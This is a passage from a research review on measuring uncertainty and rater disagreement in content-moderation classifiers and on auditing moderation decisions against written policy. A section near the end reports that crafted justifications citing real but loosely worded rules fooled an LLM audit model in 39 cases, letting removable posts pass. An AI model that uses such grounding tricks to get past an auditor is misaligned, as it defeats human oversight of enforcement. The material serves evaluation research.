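A second label for each item can be enough to tell ignorance from ambiguity. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) explains why, using a model that gives some X-rays a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. The same argument applies to a classifier that gives 1,000 posts a score of 0.5. Raters might split evenly on every post, or they might all agree that 500 are unsafe and the other 500 safe, while the classifier can't tell which are which. With one label per post, the auditor sees about 500 "unsafe" labels in either case. With labels from two independent raters, the pair disagree on about 500 posts if the posts are ambiguous and on none if they are clear.

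Most groups of posts will fall somewhere between. If m is the share of "unsafe" labels in the group and D is the share of posts on which the two raters disagree, then

- the total uncertainty, measured as a variance, is m(1 − m)
- the part due to splits among raters is D/2
- the rest is the variance of the raters' true split from post to post, which the classifier has failed to predict.

With m = 0.5 and D = 30%, the total is 0.25, of which 0.15 comes from the raters and 0.10 from the classifier. The calculation needs only scores and votes, so an outside auditor can do it without access to the classifier's inner workings.

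The disagreement rate D is an average for the group, so it can't show which posts are contested. With only two labels per post, it also can't show how disagreement is distributed across posts. A D of 30% could mean that raters split about 82 to 18 on every post, in one direction or the other. It could also mean that they split evenly on 600 of 1,000 posts and agree completely on the other 400. More labels per post would distinguish these cases, because a panel of ten would be unanimous on 13% of the posts in the first case and 40% in the second.

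Ahdritz and colleagues build this idea into a stronger kind of calibration. Their predictor outputs a mixture of possible splits, such as "60% of posts like this one are evenly split and 40% are clear". It is higher-order calibrated if, among all the posts that get a given mixture, the raters' true splits form that mixture. They prove that its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty then equals the true average for those posts, whatever the data look like, which is not guaranteed for an ordinary ensemble.

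They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, which has at least 50 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test photograph. They took an ordinary image classifier, sorted the photographs into 100 groups by its prediction and confidence, and learned the mixture in each group from the human labels. The aleatoric estimates became more accurate with more labels per photograph, and using more than two helped significantly. The photographs with the largest epistemic share mostly showed objects from odd angles or in tight crops. People identified them easily, so a better model could have done better on them.

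Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a model on pairs of labels from the start. The model predicts one rater's answer, then predicts a second rater's answer after seeing the first, which Johnson and colleagues call cheating. If the model already knows how raters split, one rater's answer gives it no new information about the next. If q is the probability of "unsafe" before the model sees an "unsafe" answer and q′ is the probability afterwards, the epistemic variance is

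q(q′ − q)

A prediction that moves from 0.5 to 0.9 gives a variance of 0.20, close to the maximum of 0.25, and one that doesn't move gives zero. If the model's predictions for pairs are calibrated, the variance also limits the model's error. For example, among posts with a variance of 0.0005, the raters' true split is within 10 percentage points of the model's prediction at least 95% of the time.

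On CIFAR-10H, an ensemble of eight networks predicted an epistemic variance of 0.014, but its actual error, measured as squared distance from the raters' split, was 0.053. A single network trained on pairs of labels predicted 0.052, and its actual error was 0.068. Johnson and colleagues then made the task harder by adding classes and scrambling the middle of each picture. The ensemble's error nearly tripled to 0.148, while its predicted variance stayed at 0.014. The pair-trained network predicted 0.134, and its error was 0.154. An ensemble's members can evidently share errors without disagreeing more, and a network trained on pairs of labels can detect those errors.

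The method assumes that the two labels are independent draws from the same population of raters. If the same two like-minded people label every post, they will agree on posts that would divide the population, and the method will count the ambiguity as model error. Accidental labeling mistakes also distort the result, because they make the pair disagree on clear posts and the method then counts part of the model's error as ambiguity.

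### Rewriting the input

An auditor can't retrain a classifier that is a commercial language model with a policy in its prompt. One substitute is to vary the examples in the prompt and treat each version as an ensemble member. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with GPT-3.5 and found that the aleatoric term averaged 0.13 for both ambiguous and unambiguous questions.

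Their own method keeps the model fixed and changes the input. A language model writes several clarifications of an unclear question, such as "'This country' refers to the US" for "Who is the president of this country?" The model under test then answers each clarified version. The method uses the same entropy formula as an ensemble, with clarifications in place of members, but the two terms swap meaning. Variation in the answers between clarifications counts as aleatoric uncertainty, and the average entropy within each clarified version counts roughly as epistemic.

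Suppose a classifier has to judge the post "William is such a Cheesehead!", where "Cheesehead" could be the football nickname or the wartime slur. It gives a 0.05 probability of "unsafe" when a clarification says that William has just left a Packers game, and 0.95 when it says that the speaker is insulting a Dutch collaborator. If the two clarifications are equally common, the total uncertainty is again 1 bit. Of this, 0.71 bits come from the difference between the two predictions, and an average of 0.29 bits remains after clarification. In an ensemble, the 0.71 bits would come from disagreement between models and indicate ignorance, but here they indicate ambiguity in the post, because only the clarification changed.

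Hou and colleagues tested whether the aleatoric term was higher for ambiguous questions. Its ROC AUC for detecting ambiguity was 0.717 with clarifications by GPT-4 and 0.898 with clarifications that people had written for the dataset. The method that varied the examples scored 0.536. Finding the relevant readings therefore seems to be the main difficulty, and newer models may be better at it. On a second dataset, where the ambiguity was in the instructions and easy to spot, the clarification method scored 0.813 with clarifications by GPT-3.5.

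Because Hou and colleagues can clarify the instructions and the question separately, an auditor could do the same with the policy and the post. If the verdict changes only when the policy text becomes more specific, the policy is the likely source of the trouble. Nobody in the study tried this on moderation, though, and the method makes two assumptions that are doubtful there:

- The list of clarifications has to be complete and sensibly weighted. If nine in ten clarifications of the Cheesehead post take the football reading, the ambiguity term drops from 0.71 bits to 0.30. If the language model doesn't know the slur, the term may vanish.
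- Unclear input has to be the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. When raters understand a post in the same way but hold different values, no clarification of the post will make them agree. If the classifier's output stays near 0.5 to reflect their split, the method will call that ignorance.

### Predicting disagreement directly

A classifier can also learn to predict how much raters will disagree, if its training data include the votes. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, gave one small language model two outputs. The main one predicts the majority label. The other predicts a disagreement score,

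d = 1 − 2 · |s − 0.5|

where s is the share of raters who call the comment toxic. A unanimous comment scores 0, a 90/10 split 0.2, a 60/40 split 0.8 and an even split 1.

Conformal prediction, which works with any model, gives both predictions a margin of error. It needs a calibration set of labelled comments that the model hasn't trained on. For each comment, it records the probability the model gave to the correct label, and it then finds the cut-off that about 90% of these probabilities meet or exceed. Suppose that is 0.3. For a new comment, every label with a probability of at least 0.3 goes into the prediction set. A comment scored 0.95 toxic gets one label, while a comment scored 0.6 toxic gets both because "not toxic" has a probability of 0.4. The disagreement score gets an interval in a similar way. A comment goes to a human moderator if its set contains both labels or if its disagreement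 interval exceeds a threshold that the moderators choose.

A set with both labels doesn't show why the model is uncertain, but the disagreement score may help. Both labels with low predicted disagreement suggest that the comment is hard for the model but would be easy for raters. High predicted disagreement suggests that the comment is contested. These inferences depend on how accurate the disagreement prediction is, and a model that hasn't learned a code word may get both the label and the disagreement wrong.

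The 90% guarantee is for how often the set contains the majority label, averaged over all comments, so the rate can be much lower for contested comments. If a tenth of the comments are contested, the sets could contain the majority label for only half of those and still reach 90% overall by covering 94.4% of the clear ones. The guarantee also assumes that new comments resemble the calibration set. Villate-Castillo and colleagues kept only comments with at least ten raters, which gave them a good estimate of disagreement but raised the share of toxic comments from 8% to 39%. Their coverage could be quite different on a platform's ordinary traffic.

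### Is the split meaningful?

Wimmer and colleagues argue that mutual information measures conflict between predictions rather than ignorance. If a classifier has no information about a new kind of scam, every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. All of its uncertainty should then be epistemic, but the formula classes 0.72 bits as aleatoric and only 0.28 as epistemic. The epistemic term reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half of an ensemble's members predict 0 and half predict 1, even though that ensemble has ruled out every probability in between. In an audit, this error would favour the developer, because the model's ignorance of the scam would be mistaken for ambiguity in the case.

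In their experiments, the aleatoric estimate fell as the models trained on more of the CIFAR-10 photographs, though the photographs were no less ambiguous. The estimate had therefore included some of the models' ignorance. Wimmer and colleagues doubt that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to total uncertainty. Before training, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If both maximums are 1 bit, the aleatoric term must be zero, even for a post that splits raters evenly.

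One response, proposed in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), is to replace entropy with variance and calculate it separately for each label. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts this version because it is supposed to avoid the flaws that Wimmer and colleagues identified. Variance does fix one flaw, which is that the entropy-based epistemic term can change when the range of plausible probabilities shifts without widening. That term is 0.039 bits if the probabilities are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.043 bits if they are spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85, while the epistemic variance is the same for both. But the classifier with no information about the scam still gets an aleatoric variance of 0.167 and an epistemic variance of 0.083, so two thirds of its uncertainty would still be counted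 as ambiguity.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, object to the two-way distinction. They argue that researchers use it for several different quantities, including the spread of the data, the accuracy of the model and how much its uncertainty would shrink with more data. The ensemble formula gives only an estimate of the last quantity, which can be far off, as they showed with very simple models that were guaranteed to converge to the truth eventually.

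They argue that one has to specify a loss function, a learning method and a way of gathering data to say how much uncertainty is reducible. All three matter for safety labels. Suppose raters see a whole thread and agree about a reply, but the classifier receives only the reply. Collecting more replies won't reduce the classifier's uncertainty, so it looks aleatoric. It becomes reducible if the company starts passing the thread to the classifier. The loss function also affects which predictions count as uncertain. With entropy, uncertainty is highest at a probability of 0.5. If the loss from a miss is ten times the loss from a false alarm, uncertainty is highest at about 0.09, the flagging threshold for those losses.

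The epistemic term, mutual information, can still help a developer decide which posts to send to raters, even if it does not measure ignorance. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that choosing new training items by mutual information worked better than choosing them by total entropy, even where mutual information was the worse estimate of long-run improvement. They suggest that it better reflects what a model would learn from the next label.

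More recent work hasn't settled the dispute. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) note that neither aleatoric nor epistemic uncertainty has a universally accepted definition. They built 13 partly synthetic datasets on which the right answer is known under a stated definition. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reviews evidence that the two estimates often rise and fall together and that epistemic measures can pick up disagreement between raters. It also discusses "epistemic uncertainty collapse", in which the epistemic term shrinks as models get larger even though their training data are still limited, so a large classifier could look as if it had nothing left to learn. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026)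 concludes that theory alone can't validate a split, and checks its aleatoric term against disagreement between human raters.

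## Does a model's uncertainty match human disagreement when tested?

If classifiers were less confident on the posts that divide raters, an auditor could find contested posts without paying for extra labels. Researchers have tested this by comparing models' uncertainty with several people's votes on the same items. They usually find that models are more uncertain where people disagree more, but the link is often weak.

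### Photographs and faces

In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) trained eight image classifiers on each of two tasks. The first task used the 10,000 CIFAR-10H photographs, which have about 51 human labels each. The second used 3,572 test faces from the FER+ dataset, each labelled for emotion by up to ten people. The classifiers learned from one label per image.

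Singh and Pakrashi measured the entropy of the human votes and of each model's prediction for each image, then calculated the rank correlation between the two (1 for identical orderings, 0 for unrelated ones). The correlations were 0.24 to 0.35 for photographs and 0.42 to 0.55 for faces. Disagreement among the eight models' labels matched human entropy no more closely, with correlations of 0.32 for photographs and 0.42 for faces.

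| | Photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| People unanimous | 35.7% | 28.0% |
| Models unanimous | 83.5% | 56.3% |
| People split, models unanimous | 50.4% | 33.5% |
| People unanimous, models split | 2.6% | 5.2% |

The 50.4% is less alarming than it sounds, because one dissenting vote out of 51 counts as a split. If no photograph were ambiguous and each rater misclicked 2% of the time, about 64% of photographs would still show a split, the same share as in the data. The votes are more divided than misclicks alone would make them, so some photographs are contested, but most of the splits are slight. The faces are better evidence because people disagreed about them much more, and the eight models were still unanimous on 46% of the faces that people disagreed on.

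The likely cause also applies to text moderation, since many safety classifiers also learn from one label per item. The numbers apply less well, because the photographs are only 32 pixels wide and people disagree about them when a blur could be a deer or a horse. A sharper picture would often settle that, but it wouldn't settle whether an insult is harmful. Judging emotions is closer to moderation, though it still involves no written policy.

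### Toxic comments and hate speech

*Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues, 2024) reports the strongest correlations for toxic text. On three sets of social media posts, a model's confidence correlated at 0.37 to 0.45 with the share of raters who agreed with the majority.

"Confidence" here means the probability that the model gives to the reference label, averaged over training. If the reference label is "unsafe" and the model gives "safe" a probability of 0.99, its confidence counts as 0.01, even though it is almost certain of its answer. A low score can therefore mean either that the model is unsure or that it disagrees with the label, and an auditor can't calculate the score for a post that has no label yet.

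A model's uncertainty is more useful for checking labels. Earlier work treated consistently low confidence as a sign that an item was mislabelled, but Anand and colleagues found that low confidence was also common on items where raters disagreed. They trained a second model to predict each rater's answer. On posts where the first model had given the reference label a probability below 0.5, the second model was more confident about the minority's answers than about the majority's. Posts had only two to five raters on average, so some of those majorities may have arisen by chance.

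*Measuring Label Ambiguity in Subjective Tasks using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Alies, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2025) correlates the entropy of a model's prediction with the entropy of the raters' votes. This measure needs no reference label. The table shows averages over three small language models.

| Training method | Emotions | Film reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels, one model | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
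| Majority labels, dropout | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Majority labels, deep ensemble | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Raters' actual votes, one model | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The hate speech posts, from Gab, had only about three labels each, which limits how well any method could predict disagreement among the raters. Suppose half of the posts split the population 90/10, the other half split it 60/40, and a model identifies perfectly which are which. Panels of three would split on 27% of the first group and 72% of the second, so even this model's correlation with the panels' disagreement would be only 0.45. Compared with that, 0.38 is quite good and 0.07 is still poor. The text evidently contains a lot of information about how raters will split, and a model that learns from majority labels loses most of it.

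Alies and colleagues also used the uncertainty scores to classify posts as ambiguous or unambiguous. On hate speech, the deep ensemble got 42.9% of posts wrong, compared with the 45.9% that would have been wrong if every post had been called unambiguous. The scores also depend on the method used. Across three methods, only 18 film-review sentences were among the 100 most uncertain under every method.

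### When several answers are right

Some of these results have a mathematical explanation. If all raters call a post unsafe, a classifier that outputs 0.5 must be wrong about the raters' split, so its uncertainty indicates error. But if raters can disagree, 0.5 may be exactly right or badly wrong. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Illusion of Certainty* that no formula based only on a model's predicted probabilities can determine which is the case. Asking the same model again doesn't help, because repeated answers only give a better estimate of the same probabilities.

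Ensembles have this problem too. When half of the members predict 0 and half predict 1, the epistemic term is at its maximum, even though their average of 0.5 exactly matches an even split among raters.

Tomov and colleagues tested uncertainty scores on factual questions. Some had one right answer and others had several, such as the name of a princess in *Frozen*. They estimated how likely each answer should be from how often the relevant facts appear in Wikipedia, which gave Elsa 67% and Anna 33%. They then checked whether the uncertainty scores could rank questions by how far a model's answers were from these shares. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, an ensemble of three language models reached 0.85 to 0.87 on questions with one answer, but only 0.50 to 0.51 on one of the two sets with several. On the most ambiguous questions, some methods tended to give higher uncertainty scores where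 the models' errors were smaller.

Wikipedia counts are a debatable standard because a model that always answers "Elsa" has a large error under them, although nobody would mark its answer wrong. But the proof doesn't depend on those counts and applies directly to raters' votes on a post.

Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) found in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* that uncertainty also predicts language models' errors less well when questions are ambiguous. Adding a separate ambiguity label improved the predictions. The uncertainty scores could hardly replace that label, because all six had a ROC AUC of only 0.54 or 0.55 for detecting ambiguity with Llama 3.1 8B on the main dataset. The model's internal activations reached 0.71 to 0.73 on that dataset, but no more than 0.60 on two others.

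Splitting the uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic components may not solve this. On the ImageNet photographs, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 between the two estimates that the standard formula produced. An auditor who looked at both would see nearly the same ranking twice. The paper also found two estimators that measured different things, with a correlation of 0.15, but they were separate methods, each good at one of the two tasks.

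### Asking a language model to predict the split

An auditor can also ask a language model directly what share of people would call a post hateful. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tried this approach in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, testing models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters on hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies.

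On a random sample of 1,000 Gab posts, the variance of the best prompted model's predicted vote split had a correlation of 0.46 with the variance of the real votes. For DeBERTa, a much smaller model trained on raters' votes, the correlation was 0.55. On chatbot helpfulness, though, it was only 0.02 for DeBERTa and 0.23 for the best prompted model, so training on votes doesn't always predict disagreement better.

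In 95% of comparisons, asking the model to state a percentage gave a better correlation with human disagreement than sampling ten answers and counting them. Sampling was better for predicting the majority label. So if an auditor asks a model the same question ten times and gets "unsafe" every time, that is weak evidence that ten people would agree.

Ni and colleagues also compared ordinary chat models with DeepSeek-R1 and related models, which developers had trained to reason at length on problems with checkable answers. On the items that divided people most, the reasoning models did better in only 18% of 50 comparisons. Making them reason for longer rarely helped, but asking the ordinary models to reason step by step helped in 70% of comparisons. In the 40 examples the researchers read, the reasoning models' output usually treated the labelling guidelines as something everyone would apply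 in the same way, while the ordinary models' output took people's different backgrounds into account.

All of these models did badly on the most divisive hate speech posts. The minority's share on those posts was between a third and a half, so a prediction of 50% could never miss by more than 16.7 percentage points. The best model missed by 17.0 points on average. Predicting 50% every time would therefore have beaten every model in the study on these posts, though it wouldn't help find which posts are divisive.

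Newer models' uncertainty may match human disagreement better. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) tested models on BABE, a set of news sentences labelled for bias. Human agreement was higher on sentences where Luna and Sonnet 5 concentrated their probability on fewer labels. The pattern was weaker and less regular for Qwen3-32B. These results are averages over groups of sentences, so they don't show how well a model's uncertainty would match human disagreement on a single post.

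### Joint doubt and confident contradiction

Comparing several models might reveal more than measuring one model's uncertainty. Rhodes (2026) proposes in *Not Self-Decidable* that real ambiguity should make all the models unsure, while confident but opposite answers suggest that the models are unreliable.

The study asked four language models whether each of 832 conditions, most of them from rules, needed judgment or could be settled by a simple fixed check. For example, a program can check that a company keeps its logs for 24 months, but not that a disclosure is "adequate". The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, with a kappa of 0.92 to 0.99, but much less on 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and guidance by FINRA, a US financial regulator, where kappa was between 0.20 and 0.50.

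Rhodes argues that ambiguity can't explain this. The models gave firm answers instead of hedging, and some tended to answer "checkable" while others tended to answer "needs judgment". Some were also inconsistent. After neutral changes to the wording, Claude Opus reversed its label on 33% of the contested conditions and 5% of the clear ones.

The word "confident" is poorly supported because the study didn't measure confidence. Its instructions required a single label and forbade hedging. Two models that assigned a label probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 would give the same opposite answers as two that assigned it 0.99 and 0.01. An auditor using this test has to record the probabilities.

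The other signs fit ambiguity too. GPT-4o called 41 of the 231 conditions checkable, and Llama called 145 checkable, including all but two of GPT-4o's 41. The two models seem to have ranked the conditions similarly but drawn the line in different places, as a strict and a lenient human rater might do with a vague rule. Ambiguity can also explain the reversals. If new wording moves a model's score by 0.1, a score of 0.55 can cross the threshold but a score of 0.95 can't, so we should expect more reversals on borderline cases. Whatever their cause, the reversals show that a single answer from such a model is unreliable.

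Models can confidently contradict each other even when each has learned its raters' views correctly. Suppose one classifier learned from American labels and another from Dutch ones. The first might confidently pass "William is such a Cheesehead!" and the second might confidently flag it, so neither would be uncertain even though the two groups of raters disagree. The reverse can happen with new slang, where every model may be unsure about a post that all raters would call a threat.

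*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared labels from 13 language models and found substantially more disagreement among them on texts that had also divided human coders. But models also disagree when one flags items more readily than another, which explains most of the contradictions between Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B on benign items in Hu's benchmark. Llama flagged so many more of these items that the two models must have given opposite verdicts on at least 75% of them.

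Agreement among models can also mislead, because a panel with a shared bias can look certain on cases it gets wrong. On 73 conditions from a credit agent's rules, all four of Rhodes's models labeled the same 41 checkable, but 7 of those needed judgment according to the reference labels. The models shared a bias toward "checkable" on these rules, perhaps because many conditions mention data fields and so look mechanical.

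Testing whether the contested conditions are ambiguous would require several careful human labels for each one. Rhodes compared the models with human labels on 53 FINRA rules, but one person supplied all the labels, so they can't show where people would disagree. On those rules, all the models leaned toward "needs judgment". Rhodes accepts that some of the contested conditions are probably grey areas.

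### What an auditor can infer

High uncertainty is a reason to ask more raters about a post. If they agree, the uncertainty came from the model, not from human disagreement, and a wrong classification is a model failure however uncertain the model was. If they disagree, the uncertainty may be appropriate, but one post can't show whether the model has learned to recognise contested cases.

Low uncertainty is very weak evidence that raters agree, especially if the classifier learned from majority labels. A developer therefore can't use a classifier's confidence to argue that a reference label is wrong. That confidence isn't good evidence that the classifier's verdict is right either. *Position*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, argues that most uncertainty methods for language models measure how consistent a model's answers are with each other, and so miss errors that the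 model repeats every time. All six general models in Hu's main comparison were overconfident.

Disagreement among several models is a modest sign that an item is contested. In Singh and Pakrashi's data, the models disagreed on 22% of the photographs that people disagreed on and 7% of the rest. For faces, the figures were 54% and 19%. If either pair of rates applied to the running example, where 10% of items are contested, about 25% of the items the models disagreed on would be contested.

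Disagreement between models may be an even worse guide to a classifier's errors. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) used a second language model to check the first one's verdicts on 898 software discussions. The two disagreed on 87 of them. The reported scores imply that the first model made about 78 errors in all, and that only 4 of them were among those 87 discussions. A random 87 would have contained seven or eight. It worked much better to have the first model score features that make a discussion hard to judge, such as strong criticism followed by a resolution. A detector based on those scores caught 69% of the model's errors.

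An auditor who sends extra raters only the items on which the models disagree would also miss many contested items. At the rates for photographs and faces, the models would all agree on 46 to 78 of the 100 contested items in the running example. The extra raters should therefore also see a random sample of the items on which every model agrees.

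## Can the written policy decide which errors count?

The methods so far compare a classifier's verdict with people's labels or try to predict how people would label the content. An auditor can instead read the policy and check whether it supports the verdict. On this view, a decision is correct if the written rules support it, even if every rater chose the other label. Two opposite decisions can both be correct when the rules allow either.

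### Auditing a decision against the rules

O'Herlihy and Català (2026) tried this in *Escaping the Agreement Trap* on more than 193,000 moderation decisions at Reddit, where they work. A model made the decisions offline, so none affected the site. The "trap" in the title is scoring a classifier against moderators' past decisions when the rules allowed more than one answer.

A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, audits each decision. It receives the post, Reddit's platform-wide rules, the community's own rules and precedents, and the classifier's decision to approve or remove. Its job is to check whether that decision follows from the rules, and it answers in a fixed order:

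1. It reasons from the rules to the decision.
2. It cites the rule that the decision rests on.
3. It rates the weight of precedent as high, medium or low.
4. It answers an "inverse check", which asks whether the opposite decision is also supportable.
5. It assigns a level of defensibility.

The order matters because a language model's later answers depend on its earlier ones, so the audit model has to commit to a rule before it gives a verdict. There are three levels:

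- **Level 1, robustly defensible:** an explicit rule directly and unambiguously authorises the decision.
- **Level 2, plausibly defensible:** the rules are ambiguous about the case but could reasonably support the decision.
- **Level 3, indefensible:** no rule authorises the decision, the post complies with the cited rule, or the reasoning relies on ideas that aren't in the rules.

Suppose a community bans personal attacks and a post calls another user's argument idiotic. Removing the post would probably be level 2, with a "yes" on the inverse check. Removing a polite question about bread under the same rule would be level 3.

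Two scores summarise the audit:

Defensibility Index = decisions at level 1 or 2 / all decisions

Ambiguity Index = decisions with a "yes" on the inverse check / all decisions

The table gives the main results. The random sample reflects ordinary traffic in 398 communities, and the balanced sample has extra contested cases.

| | Random sample | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 26,902 | 19,899 |
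| F1 against moderators' decisions | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Defensibility Index | 92.3% | 87.3% |
| Ambiguity Index | 18.3% | 24.9% |
| Share of false negatives that were defensible | 79.8% | 80.6% |
| Matched the human label but indefensible | about 6% | 5.8% |

O'Herlihy and Català conclude that about four in five of the classifier's apparent misses were valid readings of the rules. The last row counts apparent mistakes that the classifier shares with the moderator.

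### How large is the gap?

The paper's main result is a gap of 33 to 46.6 points between F1 and the Defensibility Index, but a gap would appear even if the rules were perfectly clear, because F1 ignores correct approvals while the index counts every decision. Suppose moderators remove 100 of 1,000 posts, and a classifier removes 50 of those and 50 others. Its F1 is 50%. If all 100 mismatches are real errors and the other 900 decisions are correct, its Defensibility Index is 90%, which is a 40-point gap without any ambiguity in the rules.

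A fairer comparison uses the share of decisions that match the moderators'. In the balanced sample, the classifier and the moderators disagreed on 6,760 of 19,899 decisions, so they agreed on 66%. The gap between 66% and 87.3% is about 21 points instead of 33.

That is still large, and it depends on how the audit model judged the 6,760 disagreements. It classed 1,311 of the classifier's decisions as indefensible and 5,449 as defensible. The Ambiguity Index is too low for both sides to have had a point in all 5,449. The inverse check was positive on about 4,950 decisions in the whole sample. If it was positive on 86% of the indefensible ones, as it was in one run on the random sample, only about 2,800 positive checks remain for defensible decisions. So in at least 2,600 or so of the 5,449 disagreements, the audit model found support for the classifier's decision and none for the moderator's.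 The moderators may have broken their own rules that often, or they may have been applying norms or context that the audit model didn't have.

### A lenient standard

"Defensible" includes decisions with weak support. In repeat runs on the random sample, the inverse check was positive for about 2% of level 1 decisions, 60% of level 2 and 88% of level 3. It was positive for about 22% of all decisions, so roughly a quarter of all decisions must have been at level 2. Counting only level 1 as correct would lower the index from 92% to about 70%.

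The 88% figure is also a problem for the Ambiguity Index. O'Herlihy and Català explain it as a strong rule that supports both actions, but a level 3 decision is one that the rules don't support. If a classifier approves an open threat, the opposite decision is supportable, but the case isn't ambiguous. Indefensible decisions made up nearly 30% of the index in these runs. A worse classifier could therefore make the same policy look more ambiguous, which would give its developer an excuse. Calculating the index over defensible decisions alone would avoid this.

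The standard is also easier to meet for approvals than for removals, because a removal needs a rule that authorises it, while an approval usually needs only the absence of a violation. Suppose moderators remove 10% of posts, and the audit model would accept an approval for 80% of those posts. A classifier that approved everything could then have a Defensibility Index of up to 98%.

This matters because O'Herlihy and Català propose using the indices to decide where to automate enforcement. Their "Governance Gate" allows it only in communities with a Defensibility Index of at least 90% and an Ambiguity Index of at most 15%. These communities account for 78.6% of decisions, and their indefensible rate is 2.72%, compared with 5.66% overall. An auditor would need a separate check for missed threats before relying on such a gate.

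### Can a language model judge the rules?

The indices may measure the audit model's preferences instead of the rules. O'Herlihy and Català give four replies to this objection. The most direct is a human validation study in which 121 people rated 30 cases, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the audit model's. With so few cases, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.4 to 0.8. The correlation also can't confirm the 92.3%, since it would be just as high if people ranked the cases similarly but were much stricter about all of them.

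Another reply is that an audit model biased toward the classifier would have produced a low Defensibility Index. This seems backwards, because a biased audit model would accept more of the classifier's decisions and raise the index. Such bias is a practical concern because an appendix describes using Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as both classifier and audit model on the balanced sample.

One remaining reply is that the audit model's answers change when the rules become more detailed. This shows that the model responds to the rules, but it could still misread them. The other is that a second signal agrees with the Ambiguity Index. That signal comes from the probabilities the same model assigns to its own answers, so it isn't independent evidence.

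Repeated audits give some idea of how reliable a single verdict is. O'Herlihy and Català audited 100 contested cases 1,000 times each, half of them chosen because their verdicts had flipped before. At the lowest randomness setting, 44 cases were judged indefensible in 10% to 90% of runs. The proposed decision in each case stayed the same, so the variation came from the audit. The researchers attribute it mainly to ambiguity in the rules, because the flipping cases were still about 1.5 times as unstable as the others at ten times the randomness. But a model that had difficulty interpreting certain cases would probably produce the same pattern.

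They also tested whether bad justifications could fool the audit. Their defences, which included a check that the cited rule exists, caught 115 of 123 cases with a reversed decision and 54 of 77 with false grounding. That leaves 23 false-grounding cases that escaped, but the paper's more detailed analysis counts 39. All 39 approved posts that should have been removed, citing real rules and exploiting their loose wording. Three quarters involved rules about subjective content.

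O'Herlihy and Català take the fact that the Ambiguity Index flags the same kind of rule for clarification as evidence that both tests detect vague rules. They also acknowledge that their method can't distinguish these escapes from genuine level 2 decisions. This seriously limits an auditor, because a developer's excuse for a missed threat could look exactly like a reasonable reading of a vague rule.

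The validation would be more convincing if people who know each community's rules assigned the three levels to a few hundred of the 6,760 disagreements without seeing the audit model's answers.

### What more detailed rules change

The study's strongest experiment changes only the rules. The community r/AskReddit publishes its rules as titles, as short descriptions in a sidebar and as a full wiki with examples and exceptions. The same model audited the same 37,286 decisions against each version.

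| Rules shown to the audit model | Defensibility Index | Ambiguity Index | Indefensible decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titles | 97.4% | 18.2% | 962 |
| Titles and descriptions | 98.0% | 8.8% | 757 |
| Full wiki | 98.1% | 7.4% | 722 |

Measured ambiguity fell by 10.8 points as the policy text became more detailed, mostly with the first layer of detail. For removals, ambiguity fell further, from 32.0% to 10.2%. The Defensibility Index barely changed, but an auditor who had only the titles would still have counted a third more indefensible decisions than one who had the wiki. Auditors should therefore always use the fullest version of the policy that was in force.

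More detailed rules can also bring models closer to human labels. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and gave models different amounts of policy text. On a random sample of posts, detailed enforcement rules roughly halved the share that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%.

At Cisco, Berlin and Swanda replaced paragraph-length definitions with documents that specify how to label many borderline cases (*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, 2026). The document for harassment runs to over 300 lines. When models from different companies label a conversation differently, an AI system finds the passage that caused the disagreement and drafts a correction for a person to review. In the best case, disagreement between two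 models about whether a user intended harassment fell from 22.9 to 0.4 conversations per 1,000.

People had more trouble than language models with such long policies. Three human raters disagreed about intent to commit non-violent crime in 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three language models. One reason was that people tended to assign each conversation to only one category, even when several applied. A majority of human raters can therefore misapply a detailed policy for reasons unrelated to their values.

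A low rate of disagreement per 1,000 conversations is easier to achieve when few conversations are harmful. The new definitions also exclude a lot, including abuse aimed at an AI system and fiction with no real target, and models that flag almost nothing will agree on nearly every conversation. The three leading models still had 191 disagreements. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample of these and found that most were truly ambiguous, with each model citing a different passage of the same document.

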